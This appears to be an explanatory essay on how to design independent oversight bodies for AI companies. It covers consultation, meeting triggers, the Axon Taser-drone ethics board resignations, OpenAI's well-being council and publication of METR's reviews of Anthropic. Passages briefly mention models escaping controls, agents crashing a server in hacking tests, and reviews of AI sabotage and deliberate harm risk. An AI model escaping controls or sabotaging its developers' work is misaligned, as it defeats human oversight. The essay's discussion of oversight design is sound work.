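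The Oversight Board has regular contributors too. WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, commented on the explicit images in 2024 and on the Haifa video in 2025. The Digital Rights Foundation, from Pakistan, commented on the explicit images and the Instagram video. Nighat Dad belongs to both the foundation and the board, as the Just Security essay mentions. A body should disclose a link like this beside the comment, although it does not imply misconduct and repeat contributors often know the subject best.

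The sign of this failure is that the contributors hardly change from one consultation to the next, or that none come from the places most affected. The body should publish the share of first-time contributors and the countries contributors come from, so that others can see the problem. If the range of contributors is too narrow, the body can translate its call for contributions, pay local organizations to hold meetings and select some participants at random. The board published its Haifa decision in Farsi and Hebrew, but people can no longer influence a decision by the time they read its translation.

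Sometimes the company asks for comments after it has made up its mind. Two signs of this are a launch date that it has already advertised and a request for comments only on wording. The charter can require every call for comments to name at least two options that are still open and the date on which the company will choose between them. Facebook came close to this when it designed the Oversight Board. It had already decided to create a board, but it published a draft charter with open questions and then held six workshops and 22 roundtables. Harris (2019) reported in *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions* that more than 650 people from 88 countries took part.

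Responding to a consultation also takes work, and organizers often expect people to do it without pay. The Integrity Institute's comment on the Instagram video answers five sets of questions and draws on three earlier publications. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025), on the Haifa video, is a shortened version of a longer document. A large company can give this work to its lawyers, but a small charity has to take time away from the people it helps. Victims may have to describe the same abuse to one inquiry after another.

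A consultation budget that covers venues and consultants but not participants is a warning sign. The body should pay everyone it invites a flat fee from its own fund, regardless of what they say. Paying 24 teenagers and parents $150 a day for two Saturdays would cost $7,200, less than 1 percent of what the specimen body of 13 would pay its members in a year. The body cannot pay for every unsolicited comment, but it can commission a few from groups that could not otherwise afford to write one. It should also reuse participants' earlier testimony, with their permission, instead of asking them to repeat it.

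People who never learn what became of their contribution have little reason to make another. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments had established a feedback loop with the people who commented. To detect this failure, pick a comment at random and try to find out what happened to its main argument. The remedy is a short note, published with the decision and sent to every contributor, on how the body handled each main point. For the Instagram video, it might have looked like this:

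| Main point in the comments | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the video instead of restricting it to adults | Accepted | An age limit does not stop the video from spreading or protect the woman's reputation |
| Let trusted people report for a victim | Accepted | Victims may have no account and should not have to search for the abuse themselves |
| Offer a clear way to report such videos worldwide | Accepted | The abuse is global, but Meta's special form was available only in Texas and Florida |
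| Scan posts for the faces of users who sign up | Declined | Facial recognition threatens privacy and may be biased |

The Integrity Institute also proposed limits on sexually suggestive posts from new accounts, but the board did not recommend them. A complete note would include a row for that proposal too, because leaving out declined proposals would make the board look more responsive than it was.

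### Consultation before an emergency

The main objection to consultation is that some safety decisions cannot wait for it. If a company learns that its chatbot is encouraging self-harm, a two-week call for comments would leave users in danger. Even the Oversight Board's expedited procedure, which produces a decision within 30 days of accepting a case, would be too slow. A public call could also help attackers by describing a security flaw they can still exploit.

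In less urgent cases, comments account for only a small part of the delay. The Oversight Board selected the Haifa case on November 18, 2025, closed comments on December 2 and published its decision on March 10, 2026, so the comment period took two of the sixteen weeks. A case about an AI-generated video of a female campaigner took thirteen weeks, including about two for comments. The Board selected it on June 17, 2026 and closed comments on July 2. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) records the decision on September 17 and the company's promise to comply within seven days.

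The body can prepare for emergencies by consulting in advance on questions that are likely to come up again, such as when a company should suspend a feature, how much evidence of harm it needs first, and whom it should warn. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* includes a May 2026 call for comments on how companies should govern chatbots for users aged 13 to 17, which was part of research meant to guide the whole industry and did not concern a particular incident. If members already had answers like these at an urgent meeting, they could recommend suspending a feature the same day and consult later on whether it should return.

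A company can prepare for a crisis and still respond badly. In its first year, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a crisis protocol, and Meta introduced one in 2022 after consulting outsiders. The protocol was in force during the war between Israel and Iran, but the board found that Meta still missed clear signs of abuse by the page that posted the Haifa video. Meta was also relying on outside partners to report dangerous falsehoods, but many of them told the board that the company had become less responsive.

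An oversight body should rehearse its emergency plan with the company at least once a year. It should also keep a small paid panel of clinicians, security specialists and user representatives who have signed confidentiality agreements and can answer within a day. Because so few people would advise on an emergency measure, the charter could make it expire after 60 days unless the body consults more widely by then.

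## Deciding how often the body meets

Most existing oversight bodies meet two or four times a year. This schedule is adequate for an annual review of a company's work but too slow for a product launch or a serious incident, so a charter also needs rules for meeting at short notice.

### How often existing bodies meet

DeepMind Health's independent reviewers met four times a year. They examined the company's data-sharing agreements, privacy and security measures, and products, according to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. Their second report, in June 2018, also covered the company's business model, its ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the evidence that its products helped patients. Suleyman and King (2017) of DeepMind wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the reviewers had "full access" to the work.

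The reviews were broad but slow. The reviewers first met in June 2016 and published nothing until July 5, 2017. When DeepMind (2017) responded to the UK data regulator's findings about its hospital work two days earlier, it could say only that the reviewers would report soon.

Northeastern University's AI ethics board advises outside organizations that don't have their own. It started with 44 experts and planned two meetings a year on general ethical questions, according to TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*. Some members also review products that organizations submit, so applicants don't have to wait for the full board to meet.

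The advisory forum under the EU's AI Act must meet at least twice a year (European Commission, *Article 67*). It first met on June 19, 2026, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA 2026). The forum has 174 appointed members and five permanent ones, so an equal share of a six-hour meeting would give each about two minutes to speak. Much of the detailed work therefore has to happen in subgroups, which the Commission expects members to join (European Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*).

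OpenAI promised its well-being council "recurring meetings" and "regular check-ins" but did not say how often they would happen. The council first met in October 2025, and its early discussions covered what well-being means and how ChatGPT might support it. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the members on "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT write erotica. They unanimously objected that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

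OpenAI originally planned to release adult mode at the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A briefing in January left almost no time for advice to change the design before then. The company later postponed the release several times, but it attributed the delay in March to higher-priority work, not the council's objections.

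Other plans are no more demanding. Google's 2019 council intended to meet four times a year, and the target in the White House Accord's timetable is for companies to hold one meeting of a directors' committee by January 31, 2027.

### How long a problem waits

If problems arise evenly over the year, the average wait for a meeting is half the interval between meetings. Quarterly meetings are 13 weeks apart, so the average wait is 6.5 weeks. For monthly meetings it is about two weeks. The body then needs time to investigate and write its recommendation, say four weeks, and the company needs time to reply. With Meta's 60-day deadline for replies, the average delay in weeks for a body that meets *n* times a year is:

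26/*n* + 4 + 60/7

| Meetings a year | Average wait for a meeting | Average time from problem to reply | Longest time from problem to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 weeks | 19 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 12 | 2 weeks | 15 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 52 | half a week | 13 weeks | 14 weeks |

Even a body that met every week would wait about 13 weeks for an answer. Moving from quarterly to monthly meetings saves about four weeks, while cutting the reply deadline from 60 days to 14 saves more than six. For urgent matters, a charter should therefore shorten every stage rather than only add meetings.

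These averages are optimistic because they assume that the body learns of a problem on the day it arises, which is rare. A company also chooses its own launch dates, and if it announces a product the day after a quarterly meeting, the members have to wait almost 13 weeks to discuss it.

Much can happen at OpenAI in 19 weeks. In October 2025, its chief executive proposed releasing adult mode at the start of 2026, at most three months later. In the Hugging Face episode, the company decided to resume its hacking tests only ten days after staff first became suspicious on June 27. A body that met quarterly would have had about a one-in-nine chance of meeting in those ten days.

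Models can also gain new abilities within weeks. OpenAI began training an internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. If a concern about the model had arisen on the day training began, a quarterly body would on average have received the company's reply around January 8, 2027. OpenAI also introduced an independent group in that announcement to advise it on reviewing and communicating such results, so a willing company can evidently find outside advisers within weeks.

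### Triggers and notice periods

A charter can avoid most of the wait by using triggers. Each one needs a definition that the company cannot easily dispute and a deadline for telling the members. The following terms would suit a frontier developer:

| Trigger | What counts | When the company must tell the body | When the body must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The first public announcement of a model or major feature, or its first use outside the company, whichever is earlier | 28 days before, with the test results | Within 14 days |
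| Capability threshold | A test result showing that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability that the company defined in advance | Within 3 days of the result, and before more staff or any customers get access | Within 7 days |
| Serious incident | Death or serious injury, unauthorized access to a computer system, or signs that a model is escaping its controls | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Meeting within 48 hours; first recommendations within 7 days |
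| Change to the safety policy | Any change that removes or weakens a commitment | 30 days before it takes effect | Within 21 days |

The 28 days before a release give the body two weeks to respond and the company two weeks to change the product. The definition covers trials as well as public announcements because a company may deny that a trial is a launch. In December 2025, Axon began a pilot of face recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada. The Daily Herald reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the pilot "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

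Nobody knows in advance when a model will cross a capability threshold, so the deadline has to run from the test result. This gives the company a reason to delay testing, so the charter should also fix when tests take place, for example every two weeks during training and again before release.

An incident report written within 24 hours will be incomplete, so the body should accept a single page. Including warning signs in the definition of an incident is more important. Under the wording in the table, OpenAI would have had to tell an oversight body about the suspicious activity by June 28, 2026, six days before the agents crashed its server. If the definition had covered only actual damage, the members would have heard on July 5. With the earlier notice, they might still have agreed with the staff that the test could continue, but they could have questioned that judgment.

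A change to a safety policy is rarely an emergency, so the company can give a month's notice. Neither Meta's new content rules of January 2025 nor Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a safety commitment had to take effect on a particular day.

The chair, or any three members, should be able to call a meeting if they believe a trigger has occurred, whether or not the company agrees. Members also need a way to hear about events that managers have not reported. Axon's board appointed one of its own members as an ombudsperson, whom employees could approach with ethical concerns without going through their managers.

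Too many meeting triggers would overload the body. A company may adjust a chatbot every week, and most adjustments do not need outside review. The company can send a monthly list of minor changes, and the chair can pick any that deserve a closer look.

### Subcommittees, emergency sessions and written votes

Thirteen people with other jobs cannot all meet within 48 hours every time something goes wrong. A standing subcommittee, whose members already know how the model works, can act for them. For an urgent review, the panel of five described earlier could recommend that the company suspend a feature, and the full body would confirm or withdraw the recommendation within 30 days.

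An emergency session needs its own attendance rules. If the charter requires seven members for an ordinary meeting, it might require only five for an emergency one, held by video because the members live in different time zones. The company should have to send someone with the authority to suspend the product. Otherwise, the members may spend an hour persuading an employee who can only pass on their views.

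In a written vote, members answer yes or no by email to a fixed text. This works for simple questions, such as whether to ask the company to keep a feature switched off for another week. It does not suit new problems, because members cannot question one another's reasons or improve the wording. Any two members should be able to turn a written vote into a meeting, and silence should not count as agreement.

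Embedded evaluators can watch for trouble between meetings. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study or test AI models. They evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Their terms cover discussions with employees and the publication of findings. A charter could require such evaluators to tell the oversight body when they see an event that triggers a meeting, so that the body does not depend on the company's managers to report it.

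### Axon's ethics board

In 2022, Axon announced a new weapon after giving the members of its ethics board two days' notice, although it already had a duty to consult the board.

Axon founded its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise it on policing technology that uses AI. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes two full meetings a year, usually over two days each. At first, Axon's staff used much of this time to present products, which left members little time for discussion. The company then began to send briefings in advance, often as short videos, and to schedule meetings around its product plans. The members also set up a subcommittee on face recognition, which worked by phone between meetings.

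The board could not review every product at this pace, but it influenced some. On its advice, Axon agreed in 2019 not to add face matching to its body cameras. The company also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. Its *Axon AI ethics Board* page lists three public reports between June 2019 and February 2021, including one on automated license plate readers.

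In 2021, Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire from a distance. The members studied the idea for more than a year, and another subcommittee did much of the research. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of this work. Nine board members co-wrote it, including the chair, law professor Barry Friedman.

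The members considered only what they saw as the most persuasive use of a drone armed with a Taser. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so police officers who face an armed person often use a gun. A drone could let them use a Taser from a safe distance. The members designed a pilot program in which a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before an officer could fire it. Elected lawmakers would have to authorize the drones, and the public would be able to see video of each incident.

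In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even this limited pilot. Police in the United States shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and the four members in favor thought a trial in a few cities could help reduce the number. The majority doubted the safeguards would work in practice. The country has about 18,000 police agencies of varying quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. Members had also looked at research on whether Tasers reduce violence, which had mixed results. In Chicago, police use of force rose by 10 percent overall after officers received Tasers, and gun use did not fall.

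Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On Tuesday, May 31, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that Friedman called an emergency video meeting that night and repeatedly urged the company to wait. Smith announced the plan on Thursday. The board's earlier opposition appeared about 1,200 words into the press release.

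The new plan had little in common with the pilot. Axon wanted to install drones in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that would stream live video. The members had briefly discussed schools but never evaluated the idea. They pointed out that mass shooters often wear body armor, which can make a Taser useless, and that a drone might not be able to reach the right room. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors to let drones through.

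Smith replied that he had gone public to broaden the discussion. He told Reddit users that the drone was still only an idea and that the board would have a say. He also said the board had no power over the company because Axon had deliberately invited people who were skeptical of the police. If the board could overrule management, he explained, Axon would have to add more members with the opposite view.

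On Monday, June 6, nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote that they knew they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but this time the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon paused the project the same day. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since the company did not expect a product for a couple of years, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

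### What a notice period would have changed

In its operating principles, Axon promised to discuss an ethically risky product with the board "before launching" it, but did not specify how long before or what counted as a launch. Axon could therefore argue that it had kept its promise, because it had told the members two days before the announcement and was announcing an idea rather than a product. Friedman maintains that the principles required Axon to consult the board before the announcement.

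The release trigger in the table would have settled this dispute. If Axon had notified the board on May 31, it could not have announced the drones before June 28. The members could have used the extra weeks to examine drone use in schools and to raise the body armor problem privately. Smith might also have felt less pressure to act a month after the shooting, although nobody can know that.

A notice period would not have given the members a veto. Axon had already heard their views on a much narrower plan, after a review of more than a year, and went ahead anyway. A chief executive who breaks a promise to consult may also break a notice rule, so breaking the rule should have a consequence. For example, the members' confidentiality agreements could stop applying if the company gives them less notice than it promised. Axon's agreements barred the members from discussing an unannounced product,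 so they could not warn the public until the company had announced its plan.

More regular meetings would have made little difference, since the board had a working subcommittee and met within hours of the email. But the board was slow to explain its vote, and still hadn't given Axon its reasons when the company made its announcement almost three weeks later. A charter should require a one-page summary of reasons within a week of any vote, with the full report to follow.

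The resignations temporarily stopped the project, which the vote had failed to do, but members can resign only once. In September 2022, Axon introduced a new advisory council led by one of its own executives. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found no public reports from this council on the company's website. Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, in July 2023. That September, it was still exploring armed drones, although it had not sold any.

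### The load on part-time members

Frequent meetings can exhaust people who have other jobs. DeepMind Health's reviewers struggled with even four a year on top of their reading and reports. Their chair, Julian Huppert, called the unpaid work "unsustainable" for some of them, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data*. DeepMind agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the same as a part-time director of a public hospital trust. Pay makes it easier for members to find time, but their time is still limited, so a charter should set a calendar that fits the days they have agreed to work.

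The example body described earlier has 13 members who each work 40 days a year. Four two-day meetings, with two days of reading before each, would take 16 of those days. A half-day video call in each of the other eight months would take four more. This leaves each member 20 days for triggered reviews, or 260 days in total. If a panel of five needs four days for a review, each review uses 20 working days, and the body can carry out 13 a year.

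This calendar would give members monthly contact with the company and time for about one urgent review every four weeks. If triggers occur more often, the body needs more members or more staff to do the preparatory work. Incidents come at uneven intervals, so the charter should also name substitutes for months when two panels must sit at once.

Frequent contact can also draw members into management decisions. Axon's board considered it essential to see products early, because designs are easier to change then. But a member who has helped design a feature may be reluctant to criticize it later. OpenAI consulted individual members of its council on which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents about a teenager in distress. If parents ignored those alerts, those members might have to judge whether their own advice was at fault.

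A member who has advised on a design should not sit on the panel that reviews its release. Axon's employees attended the board's meetings and joined the calls of its face-recognition subcommittee, which helped the members get answers quickly. Members also need part of every meeting to themselves, so that they can disagree with the company's staff without them in the room. The charter should not require the body's approval for routine product decisions, because managers may then leave responsibility for those decisions to the body.

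## Publishing the recommendations

An advisory council's influence depends largely on who else knows what it advised. OpenAI's council on well-being gave its best-known advice in private, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. The company had consulted many of the members informally that year. It then added specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and chose several members for their knowledge of young people. The council's job was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI promised only to keep "sharing what comes out of this work". It did not say in what form or how soon it would do so, or whether it would include advice it had rejected.

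A few hours after that announcement, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised OpenAI's own employees, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In January 2026, the council's members unanimously objected to this "adult mode". One of them pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and called the planned feature a potential "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead regardless.

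OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in late February, credited the council with helping on a new feature that lets adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. It did not mention adult mode. In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but still intended to release it. The Journal's account of the January warning appeared after the postponement.

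The Decoder describes the warning as a unanimous vote in one place and as unanimous pushback in another. A vote on an agreed text would be a formal recommendation, but pushback could mean only critical remarks. The size of the council is also unclear, because Engadget counted eight members and OpenAI's announcement lists six. Minutes and a dated list of members would resolve both questions.

Suppose the council had published its objection two weeks after the briefing. By early February, parents and regulators would have known that OpenAI's own advisers expected minors to get past the age checks. The launch was still due before the end of March, so reporters would have had time to ask how often the checks failed. According to the Journal, the system had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of underage users for adults. At that rate, as many as 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly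 underage users could have got through. When the Journal asked, OpenAI said that the system performed to industry standards and that no system could be foolproof.

OpenAI could have launched adult mode even if the council had published its warning. It postponed the feature while the warning was still private, so publicity was not necessary for a delay. The more likely benefit of publishing the council's conditions for accepting adult mode is that anyone could compare a future launch with them. The public has only a summary of two objections and one memorable phrase.

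The same problem affects OpenAI's more powerful internal reviewers. The Just Security essay criticizes the company's Safety and Security Committee because its decisions are not public. It adds that the committee's existence did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health capabilities to ChatGPT, although former employees and others had urged caution about privacy and medical risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee never reviewed those features or approved them with conditions, so their release does not show that it failed. Secrecy also hides the committee's successes. Its chair has testified that it twice asked for a model to be delayed, and a public register could record each such request in one line without describing the model's flaws.

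### DeepMind Health's published reviews

DeepMind Health's reviewers worked under better terms. They agreed from the start to publish an annual report, according to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that they had their own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, wrote the foreword to the first report before he had read it, according to an account he and King gave on the day it was published.

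In July 2017, the reviewers reported that, as far as they could establish, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google. They warned that many people suspected that it did, and that this suspicion could delay or undermine work of great benefit to patients, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). DeepMind published a written response, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), admitting that the first year had "not been an easy ride".

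Publication also let outsiders judge the reviewers. At a press briefing on the report, one reviewer tried to explain how DeepMind used AI on health data, and Quartz concluded that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure. Two days earlier, the UK's privacy regulator had found that DeepMind had handled the data of 1.6 million patients unlawfully. Readers who knew both facts had good reason to treat the panel's reassurance about Google with some caution.

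The second report, in June 2018, described the company's progress on the first year's concerns. It also set out 12 principles of ethical behavior for DeepMind Health and other health technology companies, according to the Science Media Centre. The reviewers told the company to be more open about its business model and explain how it made its money (Digital Health, *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*, 2018). They also raised the possibility that DeepMind could monopolize its field (Lovett, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). A company that controlled publication would probably have removed that passage. DeepMind instead responded on the day of release, in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018).

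The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's reports also recorded changes in its membership. The first report (2017) named nine members at the front and the 2018 report named eight, so readers could see that Mike Bracken had left. But an annual report usually comes out too late to affect a product's launch.

### What to publish and when

The body should publish its work itself, on its own website. If it has to ask the company to post a recommendation, the company can delay the post until after a launch. The following schedule would suit the specimen body of 13:

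| Item | When to publish it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | A week before a regular meeting; with the minutes after an emergency one | The subjects, with a general description of any secret product |
| Minutes | 14 days after the meeting | Who attended, who withdrew, which documents the company supplied or refused, and what the members decided |
| Recommendation | 14 days after the vote, or on the day the company announces the product if it is still secret | The full text and a one-page summary of the reasons |
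| Vote and dissents | With the recommendation | The count, and a statement from any member who disagreed and wants to explain why |
| Full report | 60 days after the vote | The evidence, the method and the arguments the members rejected |
| Register | Updated every month | Every recommendation, including any that the body has not yet published |

The exception for secret products is necessary because a company cannot be expected to let its advisers announce its plans. Reporters still get the advice on the day they write about the launch. The exception would not have applied to adult mode, which Altman had announced three months before the council's warning.

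Minutes should record decisions and concerns but not who voiced the concerns, so that members and employees can speak freely and the public still learns what worried them. Dissents should be explained in more detail. When Axon's board voted 8–4 against a trial of Taser drones, the four members in the minority had a serious argument about saving lives. Someone who saw only the result would have missed that argument and might have overestimated the majority's certainty.

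The body's reasons matter even when it agrees with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. A survey of the company's staff was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR therefore relied partly on its own tests of the model. If METR had published only the word "agree", the company's report would have looked much stronger than METR thought it was.

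METR also published two versions of that review, because Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. In one version, METR assessed the report it had received. In the other, it accounted for the planned changes, with an appendix explaining the differences. An oversight body should do the same when a company corrects a document under review. Otherwise, the public will see only the corrected document and won't know what the reviewers objected to.

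### Writing a recommendation that someone can check

A published recommendation can still be too vague to be of any use. Take an invented example: "OpenAI should do more to keep minors out of adult mode." The company could accept this, add a warning to the sign-up page and truthfully say that it had done more. A checkable version needs a named addressee, a specific action, a deadline and a measure of completion:

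> The head of ChatGPT should commission an outside test of the age check, to be finished by June 30. The tester should recruit 2,000 volunteers aged 13 to 17, with their parents' consent, and ask them to try to pass as adults. OpenAI should not release adult mode in any country unless the check wrongly accepts 12 or fewer of them. OpenAI should publish the result the day it receives it.

The recommendation is addressed to one person, so the product and safety teams cannot each assume that the other is responsible. The volunteers would try to deceive the age check because the council reportedly worried that minors would get around it, and a test with honest users would not address that. The volunteers would test only the age check, so none of them would see any erotica.

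The limit is 12 because a check that wrongly accepted 1 percent of minors would admit about 20 of the 2,000 on average, and 12 or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate for volunteers like these is below 1 percent. At the 12 percent rate in the Journal's report, the check would admit about 240 and clearly fail.

Being precise also helps members see what they are accepting. Even an error rate of 1 percent would let in a million of 100 million underage users. Members might then ask for a second safeguard or recommend that OpenAI drop the feature.

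Some good advice has no obvious metric. For example, a council may think that a chatbot's tone encourages dependence but not know how to measure this. It can then ask the company to commission a study by a set date, using a published method, and recommend a change of tone after seeing the results. The company should not be able to reject a concern merely because nobody has measured it yet.

### The case for confidentiality

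Companies have strong reasons to keep some safety-relevant information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two. Some information could help attackers, such as the details of a security flaw, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models.

Protecting trade secrets can also serve the public. If an outside reviewer learns what made one company's research faster, publishing it may help every competitor speed up too. People who fear a race between AI companies have reason to want that information kept secret, even if the company's own motive is profit.

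Legal liability makes written advice risky for a company. If a council warns that a feature could harm teenagers and a teenager is later harmed, the warning is evidence that the company knew. This is a practical concern for OpenAI, which reported in February 2026 that a court had coordinated several mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A cautious company lawyer might advise managers not to ask the council about such risks at all.

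Publication may also make people less candid. An engineer who expects their doubts to be reported in the news will probably keep quiet, and a member may not raise a half-formed objection that later turns out to be right. The body could then lose information its advice depends on. Anthropic's arrangement with METR reflects this trade-off. The company gives METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, and METR publishes its conclusions but not everything they are based on.

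These arguments justify withholding some evidence and keeping conversations private, but they seldom justify withholding the recommendation. The reported objections to adult mode, for example, contained no code or figures on computing power. From the public's point of view, liability is a poor reason to hide a recommendation, because people have an interest in knowing that a company was warned. A charter cannot remove the legal risk, but it can get the company to accept publication before there is a particular warning to fear.

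Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also argues that outside experts' conclusions cannot replace published evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant's short opinion is useful because accountants broadly agree on how to examine a company's books. AI evaluators have no such agreement and will find it harder to reach one if they cannot see the evidence behind one another's judgments.

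### Delays, private annexes and outside redaction

Delayed publication works for information that needs to stay secret only for a time. For example, the body can publish a recommendation about a security flaw once the company has fixed the flaw, or after 90 days if the company has not asked for more time. Until then, the public register should show that the recommendation exists, why the body is withholding it and when it will be published. Delay works poorly for advice about a launch, because people may already be using the product by the time they can read the advice.

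A private annex lets the body give the company detailed evidence while publishing a summary. METR did something similar for a report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' step-by-step reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. This arrangement persuaded four competitors to take part, but it also let the companies under review control which non-public evidence readers could use to judge the result.

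An outsider can check a company's redactions. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the redactions as well as the argument, so readers had a second opinion on what Anthropic had removed.

A document may leave out a great deal even if nothing is redacted. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not examine whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A redaction rule should therefore require a list of all the evidence behind each conclusion,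 including evidence the public cannot see.

The company should be able to propose redactions, and the retired judge who settles disputes over access could decide on them. The clause might read:

> The body will send the company each recommendation within 7 days of the vote. The company may propose redactions within 4 days, with a reason for each, and the arbiter will decide within 3 more days. The published text will show where each redaction was made, the reason for it, and the date it ends. The company may not redact the recommended action, the vote, or a finding that it has broken a promise.

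This fits within the 14 days in the schedule. The arbiter will need a technical adviser, because a judge cannot tell whether a number about model training would help a competitor. Some secrets will be hard to mark without revealing them, and the arbiter could approve a vaguer label for those.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows how much an outside reviewer can publish when the company controls redaction. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

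Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from the main stages of training, and figures on computing power. It also shared its forecasts for a future model and its own estimates of how much AI was helping, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

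Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might keep research from speeding up further.

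METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protection is valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are.

METR's published numbers indicate that Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, but they are weaker evidence for the size of the change. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous. Part of the estimate comes from a score that combines many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses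 give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

The cause of the acceleration is much harder for a reader to judge. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. One researcher said AI had made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Some of the evidence that helped METR weigh these explanations is missing from the public version, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

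METR's access still produced one finding that no outsider could have made. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The version it gave METR was less definite, calling it "plausible" that the speed-up was more than twofold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

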